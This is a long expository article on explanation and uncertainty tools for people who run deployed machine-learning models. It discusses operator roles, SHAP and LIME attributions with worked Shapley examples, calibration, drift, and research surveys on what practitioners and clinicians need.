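# Explanation and Uncertainty Tools in Deployed AI: What Operators Need and What Research Provides

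## The people who run AI systems and the tools built for them

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to flag patients who may deteriorate, and factories use them to forecast breakdowns. More recently, companies have started using language models to answer customers and carry out tasks in several steps. Most of these systems give only a result, such as a score, a label or a paragraph of text. An explanation or uncertainty tool may add an account of which parts of the input led to the result, an estimate of how far off the result might be, or a warning that the system no longer behaves as it did in testing.

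These tools are intended for operators, meaning anyone who runs an AI system in production, where its output has real consequences. Operators do not all have the same job.

### Three kinds of operator

A model builder is the engineer or data scientist who trains, deploys and maintains a model. The builder decides whether to repair a data feed, drop an input, retrain the model or leave it alone. A case reviewer, such as a fraud analyst, a doctor or a maintenance planner, decides one case at a time, with the model's output available. A validator, who may work inside or outside the organisation, checks whether the model is fit for use. The validator's decision to approve the model, restrict it or send it back covers thousands of cases at once.

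Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) drew a similar division in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies. They distinguished model builders, "breakers" and consumers. Their consumers are roughly the case reviewers, and include engineers who forecast failures in expensive machinery. Their breakers are a wider group than validators, and include auditors, product managers and subject experts who look for faults in a model. Hong and colleagues also note that one person can hold several of these roles. At a small plant, for example, the engineer who trained the model may be the only person able to check it.

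That arrangement fits poorly with the purpose of validation. Validation is an established job in American banking, and the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, divides it into three parts: examining whether the model's design and assumptions hold up, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. The regulators want validators to have the expertise to challenge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. The guidance mentions explanations only in passing, as one check that may be more practical than studying the theory behind a model. It is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that wants to validate a language model has to work out its own approach.

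### A pump with a 60% chance of failing

In a hypothetical example, a model monitors a few dozen pumps at a plant using sensor readings of vibration, temperature, pressure and motor current. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025), a study of real pumps at an industrial site, identifies these as the key signals for rotating equipment. On Monday, the model estimates a 60% chance that pump 7 will fail this week. The maintenance planner can stop the pump now and lose a day's production, or wait for Saturday's planned shutdown and risk a breakdown before then.

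A feature attribution would break the 60% down by input. Suppose the model gives the plant's pumps 8% on average. For pump 7, vibration might add 38 percentage points, temperature 17 and motor current 3, while pressure subtracts 6, which brings the total to 60%. The planner now has a reason to send someone to inspect the bearing. Shapley values, a method from game theory, are a common way to calculate these contributions.

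*On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), which applies attributions to dairy-processing equipment, warns that a negative value moves one prediction towards "normal" relative to the model's average output, but does not show whether that input makes the model more or less accurate. To find that out, the builder has to remove the input and measure the model's accuracy again. The 38 points for vibration also don't establish it as a cause. Bolting the pump down harder might reduce the vibration reading and lower the model's figure while leaving the bearing just as worn.

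This kind of attribution is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after training. Some models don't need one because a person can read them directly, such as a rule that flags any pump above a given vibration and temperature. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, favour interpretable models of this kind where feasible, but note that many modern models, including language models, have no known equivalent that a person could read. For those models, a post-hoc explanation is often the only kind available.

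That separation raises the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. If the model relied on hours since the last service, which rise along with vibration, an attribution that credits vibration is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to an engineer. An attribution that credits the sensor's serial number may be faithful even though it looks absurd, and the model builder would want to see it.

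An uncertainty tool might also estimate, with 90% confidence, that pump 7 has between 30 and 400 running hours left. That 90% is credible if the tool is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the observed frequency. About nine in ten of its 90% intervals should contain the true lifetime, and about six in ten of the pumps that the model rates at 60% should fail. Checking this requires a record of many pumps.

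*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) reports such a check. Intervals with a 95% label contained the true remaining life in 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of test windows in three scenarios. The paper suggests that a planner could remove a compressor once the lower end of the interval crosses the safety limit, without waiting for the central estimate to cross it. The figures are good, but each is an average over all the test windows. Intervals that are slightly too wide early in a compressor's life and slightly too narrow near the end, when the planner acts, could produce the same averages.

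The drift alarm concerns the model more than the pump. Drift is a change, after deployment, in the data a model receives or in the relation between data and outcome. On Monday the alarm shows that vibration readings across the plant no longer resemble the training data. Technicians may have fitted new sensors in the spring. The plant may have started pumping a thicker liquid, so that high vibration no longer means what it did. Or the pumps may be wearing out, in which case the model may be right about all of them. The alarm looks the same in all three cases. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) quotes one organisation that could already compute how far each input had drifted and wanted to compare that with how much each input affected the model.

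With all of this on the screen, every operator at the plant still has something to find out:

| | After the attribution | After the interval | After the drift alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Is vibration a sign of wear here, or a quirk of one sensor? | What extra data would narrow it? | Retrain the model or repair the sensors? |
| Case reviewer (the planner) | Does the bearing need replacing today? | Will the pump last until Saturday? | Does Monday's 60% still count? |
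| Validator | Does the model lean on sensible inputs for the other pumps too? | Does the 90% hold for old pumps as well as new ones? | Who must act on the alarm, and when does the model come out of service? |

What the plant wants from its planner is appropriate reliance: following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, keep this apart from trust, which is an attitude. A planner may distrust a model and have to go by it anyway. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Someone who stops every pump the model flags will do well if the model is usually right, without having exercised any judgement. (The definition fits yes-or-no advice better than it fits probabilities. If the planner stops pump 7 and finds a sound bearing, that does not make the 60% wrong,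 or the planner.)

Extra information does not always help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not its photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence of correctness. Participants who could see both assessments still followed the system more often when the two agreed, and behaved no differently when they clashed.

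### Two gaps between a tool and its user

An uncertainty tool may not perform as claimed, as when its 90% intervals contain the true lifetime only 70% of the time. It may also perform as claimed and still not give operators what they need. An interval from 30 to 400 hours can be correctly calibrated but hardly help a planner who has to choose between Monday and Saturday.

Explanations have the same two gaps. An explanation may not be faithful to the model, and a faithful one may not be useful to the operator. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases and rarely sufficient. A counterfactual explanation, one of their examples, identifies a small change to the input that would have altered the output. It can match the model perfectly and still be useless if that change is to a person's age, which no one can alter. Likewise, an operator can't act on being told that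 Pump 7 would be fine if it were six years younger. Moshkovitz and colleagues also allow that a user who only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output may not need a faithful account of the model.

### Three levels of testing

The gaps a researcher can detect depend on the test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels by how much of the real situation they keep. The same levels apply easily to tests of intervals and alarms.

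Functionally-grounded evaluation scores an explanation with a formula and involves no human participants. For instance, an evaluator can blank out the inputs that the attribution ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls from 60%. This takes little time or money, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the kind of model is understandable, or when a method is still immature.

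Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task. They might look at pump attributions and guess what the model will predict, which researchers call forward simulation. Or they might pick the better of two explanations. This kind of evaluation suits general questions, such as which format people understand fastest under time pressure. That matters in a plant because the planner may have only minutes.

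Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool with its real users, on their real task, with real data. Planners would schedule work on real pumps, some with the tool and some without, and the researchers would count breakdowns and needless stoppages. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another person helps with the same task. These studies are slow and expensive. Experts have little time to spare, and if pumps rarely fail, a study may have to run for months before it produces a result.

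Their rule is that a paper's claims should match its tests. A paper that reports only automated scores can claim better scores, but not yet that planners will make better decisions.

### Why a good result may not carry over

Automated scores rate an explanation but don't measure what a person gets out of it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the link directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They generated artificial curves in which a small peak or dip determined the class, and presented the classes to 200 participants as an AI's decisions. They laid a heatmap over each curve to mark the part that mattered, and it overlapped the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds, the groups correctly predicted the AI's decision on new curves 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

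Correctness did matter, but going from 55% to 70%, which would look like solid progress in a methods paper, produced no meaningful gain. Even with perfect heatmaps, some people predicted well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could name the pattern afterwards.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard metrics with ratings from 167 people and also found generally weak correlations, which changed from dataset to dataset. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, but a metric needs a strong correlation with people's ratings to replace them. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) measured performance instead of opinions, and found that automatic scores for attribution maps on images correlated poorly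 with how well people and AI did together. In telling dog breeds apart, people working with the maps did worse than the AI alone.

People may prefer different explanations in a simplified task than in the real one, because the task changes what they pay attention to. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked one group of online participants to predict what an AI would decide about the fat content of a meal, and another group to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. One version of the AI explained its decisions with pictures of similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, while 63% in the judging task preferred the one that listed ingredients.

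Participants' preferences were also a poor guide to which explanations helped them. When the AI was wrong, participants who judged the meals got 63% of the answers right with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredient lists, which they liked better. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains much of the contrast between the two tasks. People who have to predict the AI must study the explanation, but people judging a meal can skip it, as can a busy planner with several alerts to clear.

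That experiment changed the task but drew its participants from the same online marketplace both times. Real users also differ from those participants. An experienced planner knows what a failing bearing sounds like, is accountable for the outcome and works with the same model for years, whereas the participants who judged meals saw 24 plates of food in about ten minutes. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and many use crowd workers, who may not behave as people do in real use. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Studies that involve people at all make up only 0.7% of the explainable-AI literature, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), and a number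 of those had only two or three domain experts.

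## What operators ask for and what researchers study

Most of what researchers know about what operators want comes from interviews. In one of the earliest sets, Bhatt and colleagues collected the views of about fifty people in about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells such tools, led those conversations. The other thirty or so described how their organisations already used explanations. About a third of this second group worked for universities, think tanks and other non-profits, so not everyone was running a model in production.

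### Engineers as the main users

The data scientists without tools named four needs. Most struggled with debugging and wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One had 60 features and suspected that 5 might do as well. Several worried about monitoring and wanted an alert when live data drifted from the training data. Companies whose models made decisions about people wanted transparency, which in practice meant reasons to give a customer who complained. Financial firms wanted help with audits, because their risk and legal teams review every model before it goes live. One check they had in mind was to change an input slightly and see whether the output jumped.

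Model builders debug and monitor models, and validators audit them. None of the four needs involves helping case reviewers decide cases, probably because everyone in the group was a data scientist.

Organisations that already had explanations also gave them mostly to engineers. Bhatt and colleagues describe eight deployed uses in detail. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Six of the eight were feature attributions. In all eight cases, the organisations chose between explanation methods using formulas, such as a check that the attributions add up to the model's output. The list has no information on whether the loan officers made better decisions.

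Explanations seldom reached the people affected by the decisions. They often contradicted domain experts, and organisations generally assumed the expert was right. Some organisations had an expert vet each explanation before a user saw it. This makes sense if the model has learned a coincidental pattern, since an explanation that exposes it is useful to engineers but awkward to show to customers. Some explanations were also too slow to compute in real time, and some risked revealing private training data. More fundamentally, organisations had no settled way of deciding why they wanted an explanation. One research scientist told the interviewers that senior managers had pushed for explainability, and in some places it had become a formality.

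These interviews are several years old, but little has replaced them. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommenders, still relies on them for the claim that engineers mainly use explanations to debug. It also describes research on engineers' needs in its field as sparse.

Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed had tried LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs, or SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They were generally uneasy with both. One found that LIME gave very different results from run to run, depending on the random seed. After deployment, the hard part of debugging was often working out whether the fault lay in the model at all. One interviewee described the tedious work of establishing whether the model or the data engineering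 around it was to blame, and then finding the right people to fix it. A feature attribution covers only the model, so it can't show which of the two is at fault.

Practitioners also wanted explanations they could use to persuade colleagues. A scientist who had built a model to detect faulty oil pumps said that stopping a pump costs money and that the manager will ask why it was stopped. Bank sales staff were often keener than customers to know why a model had refused a loan, because they hoped to turn the refusal into an approval. Explanations used this way have to convince people, and an unfaithful explanation may do that better than a faithful one.

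### What clinicians ask for

Hospital interviews provide more detail on what case reviewers need. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the model was trained on, how many there were and whom the developers had left out, so they could judge whether their own patient was similar. They also wanted clear warnings about when not to use the model.

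The clinicians were less happy with the usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), which is how reliably a model ranks patients who will have a complication above those who won't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. One clinician said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be poor if its balance of missed cases and false alarms was wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what such figures meant each time but couldn't say whether they were good.

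Very little of this is what researchers mean by explanation. The training population and the false-alarm rate are the same for every patient, so a developer could print them on a single page. The request for information that varies by case came from the AI experts, who wanted an uncertainty band to show when a patient is unusual for the model. Some experts also suggested that the software should withhold predictions outside its scope. Clinicians were split on this, and some thought the decision should be theirs.

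Later the same year, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reread these sixteen interviews and questioned their earlier study's assumption that better information would be enough to ensure appropriate use. They found that clinicians cared most about how much weight to give an output and what to do about it, while AI experts concentrated on performance metrics and model settings. Clinicians also worried about who would be responsible for a wrong output. Most felt unable to assess a system themselves and left that to developers and review boards.

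One clinician described entering an age of 70 into a model for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient might respond to the treatment. This is risky, because a fit 80-year-old may not have the same risks as an average 70-year-old. But it addresses the treatment decision, which a list of the inputs behind the original prediction does not.

The second study offers a new interpretation but draws on the same clinicians. Only 8 of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and Mingels and colleagues suspect that these eight were more enthusiastic about technology than most.

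*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, reached similar conclusions about action. It covered 16 studies of hospital staff who had seen systems with explanations. In nine of them, staff used the explanation to check the model's output, and in eight they wanted information they could act on. "What you want are modifiable things," one participant said. A history of high blood pressure, for example, can't be modified. In four studies, participants had trouble reading plots of Shapley values.

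It is reasonable to want modifiable inputs, but most of the systems were not built for this. As with the vibration reading on pump 7, changing an input that moved the prediction may not help the patient. A hospital that wants to know what to change needs evidence about treatments, which a more readable attribution plot won't provide.

Clinicians can also misjudge a model when they use its explanations as a check. In several of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, clinicians trusted an explanation when it matched what they already knew. In one, developers hoped explanations would reveal new knowledge, while clinicians wanted them to confirm existing knowledge. A clinician who accepts only familiar reasons will catch some of the model's mistakes, but will also reject the model when it has detected something real that the clinician missed.

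In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The interviewers showed them explanations from two methods for the same patient, each listing three main factors. In one scenario, only one of the methods identified the vital sign that later triggered the alarm. The disagreement didn't bother participants much as long as the alert itself was accurate, and they would examine the patient anyway. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and six asked for information about the prediction's certainty or possible bias.

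That tolerance may not carry over to a ward. Every alert in the scenarios was correct, but a nurse at the bedside doesn't yet know whether an alert is correct and might use the explanation to check. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that clinicians need explanations less as they get used to a tool. None of the participants reported having used an AI-driven decision tool, and each gave one interview, so this is a forecast about their own habits. The forecast is plausible, but only a study that follows users over months could confirm it.

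The same weakness affects much of the hospital evidence. Most of the systems in the review by Van Dort and colleagues were prototypes or not yet in use. Another review, *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (2025), was initially limited to implemented systems but found too few studies, so it included simulated systems as well. Clinicians are therefore often describing what they expect to need, and it takes an experiment to find out whether an explanation makes them more accurate.

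### What researchers publish

To measure what researchers study, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The model classed 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as containing a formal definition of explainability. It classed 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as claiming a study with human users.

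The questions concern what papers claim, so the 56% includes both good and bad tests. To check the labels, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The checks were also spread over 20 different questions, or roughly one check each. The 77% would remain a large majority after any likely correction, but an error rate of 12% could account for the entire 11% figure for user studies.

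The low number is still believable, since the share was even lower in the survey of explainable-AI papers mentioned earlier. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, and they found about 19% at each of the two conferences they checked separately in 2025, one on computer vision and one on language processing.

To learn about practice, they also surveyed 34 people with direct experience of post-hoc explanations, each of whom described a recent project. Comparing the answers with the papers shows that practitioners and researchers favour different methods. Concept-based explanations describe a model's behaviour in terms of ideas a person might recognise, such as stripes in an image. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations inside a model.

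| | Papers (617) | Survey respondents (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 18% | 70.6% |
| Concept-based explanations | 31% | 29.4% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 11.8% |
| User study | 11% | 11.8% |

The method rows count a paper by its main subject, while a respondent could name several methods, so the order within each column means more than the gap between columns. Feature attribution doesn't seem settled to its users, although researchers may have moved on from it because it is a mature technique. Respondents mentioned feature attribution 24 times and named 16 different techniques. More of them chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

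### What users of the methods report

Among the 34 respondents, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Fitting explanations into an existing workflow or system was difficult for 38.2%. Yet 44.1% said that explanations had helped significantly, 32.4% said they had helped moderately, and only one person reported no help. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study at Daimler Truck, examines an earlier step, namely how well the usual ways of drawing up software requirements cope with explainability.

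Of the 34 respondents, 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful and 15 didn't know how to check them, so at least seven found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them. They may be right, since an explanation can draw an engineer's attention to a real bug even if nobody has measured its faithfulness. But five respondents said they had assumed their explanations were correct because they matched what they expected, and an explanation chosen that way is unlikely to reveal anything surprising.

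The sample can't support precise figures. Even if the 34 respondents had been drawn at random from all users, the 44.1% figure would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 60%. They weren't drawn at random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. A bigger limitation for anyone interested in operators is that 70.6% of the respondents worked in academia and six people (17.6%) worked in industry, so the survey is better evidence about researchers who apply explanation methods than about fraud teams or plant engineers.

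A group drawn more from industry was less positive. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explanations for language-processing systems, most of them in industry. All had used SHAP, LIME or both, and 11 of the 15 said that current methods were not sufficient for their goals. This is consistent with the other survey, because a tool can be helpful without being sufficient.

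The complaints were fairly practical. Explanations took too much memory and time to compute, and some software libraries were no longer maintained. An engineer could produce an explanation for a medical text but lack the medical knowledge to interpret it. Participants also found large language models too big and complex for their usual methods. Most of the uses they described involved classifying text, for example as hate speech or not, where it is at least clear which output needs explaining. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 expressed interest, and found the fifteenth participant through a referral. Their sample is therefore no more random than the others, but its members had tried to use these methods in real projects.

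### The case for foundations before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute these problems to researchers building methods before agreeing on what an explanation is for. If a method has no stated purpose, no experiment can show that it fails. LIME, for example, requires its user to decide which inputs count as similar. This choice affects the result, but nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation it is supposed to control.

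Researchers also test faithfulness in different ways. One test scrambles the model's learned weights and checks whether the explanation changes. Another alters the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and a third retrains the model without them. A method can pass one test and fail another, so two papers can each report a faithful method and leave the reader unable to tell which to use.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers first define what a method explains, to whom and for what purpose. Researchers would then state which properties the explanation needs for that purpose, test for them, and specify what the user can do with the result. For instance, a model builder can retrain a model, while a doctor may want to impose a safety limit and have no authority to retrain it. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want a pause on new methods, and they exempt research on model internals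 that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

They also propose a way to run fewer user studies. Researchers would first test whether explanations with higher automated scores lead real users to do better at a particular task. If they do, the score could replace some of the later user studies on that task. In the pump example, a faithfulness score would be useful evidence once planners who saw higher-scoring attributions had fewer breakdowns and needless stoppages. The heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which some improvements in correctness didn't help participants, suggests that many scores would fail this test.

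Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three possible objections, including that the field is too young for foundations and that it would be a waste to build theory around broken methods that should be discarded. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and evaluations that any future method would have to meet, not theorems about existing methods. This is a good answer, but it makes the proposal more modest than the word "foundations" suggests, since a researcher could state a goal and a test in the same paper as a new method.

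Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years to become useful. Defenders of foundational work reply that clear principles could bring larger and more lasting gains than a series of small adjustments, and prevent wasted effort. This prediction may be right, but their own survey gives the critics some support, since three-quarters of respondents said that today's methods had helped at least moderately.

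The hardest objection is that deep learning produced working methods long before the theory, which is still incomplete, and explainability might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that anyone could see deep learning's progress because predictive performance improved on shared benchmarks. Explainability has no comparable signal of progress, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion. This is their strongest reply, and it fits well with the finding that 44.1% of respondents couldn't check an explanation's quality.

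### How far the surveys support it

The surveys are good evidence that explanation researchers seldom test their products on people, but weaker evidence that missing definitions are the cause. The 77% share of papers with new methods is hard to judge because Moshkovitz and colleagues offer no comparison with other areas of machine learning, where new methods are also the usual way to get published. The language model also classed 76% of the papers as claiming some concrete benefit, such as finding a model's errors. Those claims may be weak, but the survey did not examine them.

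The 617 papers also don't match the argument well, because it concerns post-hoc explanations. The language model classed only a quarter of the papers as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models, and half as mainly about models that are interpretable by design, which Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer. Some of the rest may be scientific work on model internals, which they exempt from their argument. A survey limited to post-hoc methods with a stated user would test the argument better, and its results could support the argument more or less than these do.

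Judging by their complaints, operators would benefit most from the part of the proposal that calls for testing explanations on particular tasks with the people who do them. A formal definition of explanation would not help an engineer work out whether a fault is in the model or the data feed, maintain an abandoned software library or make a deterioration alert more accurate. It might help the respondents who couldn't judge an explanation's quality, provided that it named their task. Researchers can begin the testing with feature attributions, which most of the respondents already use.

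## Feature attributions as a tool for debugging models

A model builder who is debugging an odd output usually has a long list of inputs that might have caused it, and a feature attribution shortens that list. But one of the data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed asked how to divide importance between correlated features. The answer depends on how a method calculates its scores, and SHAP and LIME calculate them quite differently.

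### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP treats a prediction as the winnings of a team game. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output. The calculation goes like this:

1. Take a background sample, usually from the training data, and average the model's output over it.
2. Choose a group of inputs and fix them at the values they have in this case. Fill in the other inputs from the background sample, run the model on each filled-in version and average the results.
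3. Add one more input to the group and note how far the average moves.
4. Repeat for every possible group, and take a weighted average of the movements for each input.

In symbols, the Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $p$ inputs, $S$ is any group that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average output from step 2. The fraction is the weight, which equals the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$ when the inputs are added one at a time in random order. The values for all the inputs add up to the gap.

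The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so seven inputs give 128 groups and twenty give over a million. For models with many inputs, software therefore estimates the values from a sample of the groups.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. They describe how the output changes near this case, and they don't have to add up to any particular total.

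The two methods can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose the estimated risk of pump failure rises with vibration until 7 mm/s and then stays at 60%, and pump 7 is vibrating at 11 mm/s. Changing that reading slightly doesn't affect the output, so LIME gives vibration a value near zero. SHAP compares pump 7 with the rest of the plant and gives vibration a large positive value. Both are correct, because heavy vibration is why pump 7 scores above average, but reducing it slightly wouldn't lower the score.

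### One prediction, two correct attributions

Even two versions of SHAP can disagree, because step 2 doesn't specify how to fill in the missing inputs. For example, suppose a simplified pump model's output depends only on vibration, but the data also include temperature, and hot pumps tend to vibrate. The output for pump 7 is 0.60 and the average is 0.10, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.50 among the inputs.

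One option is to fill in the missing vibration value independently of temperature, using values from pumps chosen at random. Fixing pump 7's temperature then has no effect on the vibration values used, and the expected output stays at 0.10. The other option is to fill it in conditionally, using only pumps that are about as hot as pump 7. Most of those pumps vibrate heavily, and their expected output is 0.50.

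| Inputs fixed at pump 7's values | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vibration only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Temperature only | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Two inputs can join in only two orders, each with a weight of one half. In each line below, the first bracket is the movement when the input joins first, and the second is the movement when it joins last.

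- Independent, vibration: ½(0.60 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.50
- Independent, temperature: ½(0.10 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.60) = 0
- Conditional, vibration: ½(0.60 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.50) = 0.30
- Conditional, temperature: ½(0.50 − 0.10) + ½(0.60 − 0.60) = 0.20

The independent version shows how the model works. Suppose the temperature sensor failed last night and an engineer needs to know whether the failure affected this morning's 60%. Zero is the right attribution for this question, because the model never uses temperature. An engineer who saw the conditional 0.20 might waste a day on the sensor.

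The conditional version measures what an input reveals. It suits a validator who wants to know whether the scores vary with something the model doesn't use directly, such as the pump's manufacturer. Its drawback for debugging is that it can give a large attribution to a completely irrelevant feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions this problem in its review of earlier counterexamples.

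Independent filling also has a drawback, because it pairs pump 7's high temperature with the low vibration of some cool pump, a combination that may not occur in any real pump. This is harmless here because the model ignores temperature. If a model uses both inputs, though, the attribution will partly depend on the model's outputs for such combinations, which nobody has had reason to check.

Both versions give the same total for vibration and temperature together, 0.50. More generally, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on neural networks that attribute their outputs to groups of features, proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed. The engineer can't tell from a group total which of the two sensors to inspect, but using the total avoids a split that depends on the filling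 method.

Correlated features cause a further problem when the builder retrains the model. If temperature and vibration carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on vibration and the next an equally accurate model that relies on temperature. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking changes when the model's reliance on the features changes, a stable one stays the same across training runs, and a complete one doesn't allow ties. Lean, a proof checker, has verified the proof. An engineer can look for the problem by retraining a few times and comparing the rankings. If vibration and temperature swap places, their order in any one run means little.

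### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, were the first to study how practitioners deal with conflicting attributions. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who worked with these methods daily. Almost all the time, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree on the top features, their order, or their signs. All but one thought the raw values weren't comparable, which is sensible because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

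The team then compared six methods on four datasets. Two were LIME and SHAP, and the other four were based on gradients, the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. One model was a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. On a news classifier, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

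On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches of the picture, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on how the input is divided into features, and a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another.

To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 participants, about half from industry. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another 32% were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence about the prediction being explained, but participants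 had little else to base a choice on, since they were looking at charts in an online survey and couldn't experiment with the model.

The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and the other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is small, but newer evidence is consistent with it. In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 47.1% of respondents had chosen a method because it was popular, and 26.5% had trouble deciding how to set its parameters.

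*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree more about it, with the builder controlling how much they agree. This might make the model easier to work with, especially if the model ends up simpler. It wouldn't show that the explanations are right, since two methods can miss the same thing.

Evidence from tests on language models is still limited. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three methods on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, gave steady results and highlighted words such as "wonderful". SHAP's values varied noticeably with the background data and with small changes in the input. Attention rollout, which tracks how much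 weight the model places on each word as it processes the text, was fast but often highlighted punctuation.

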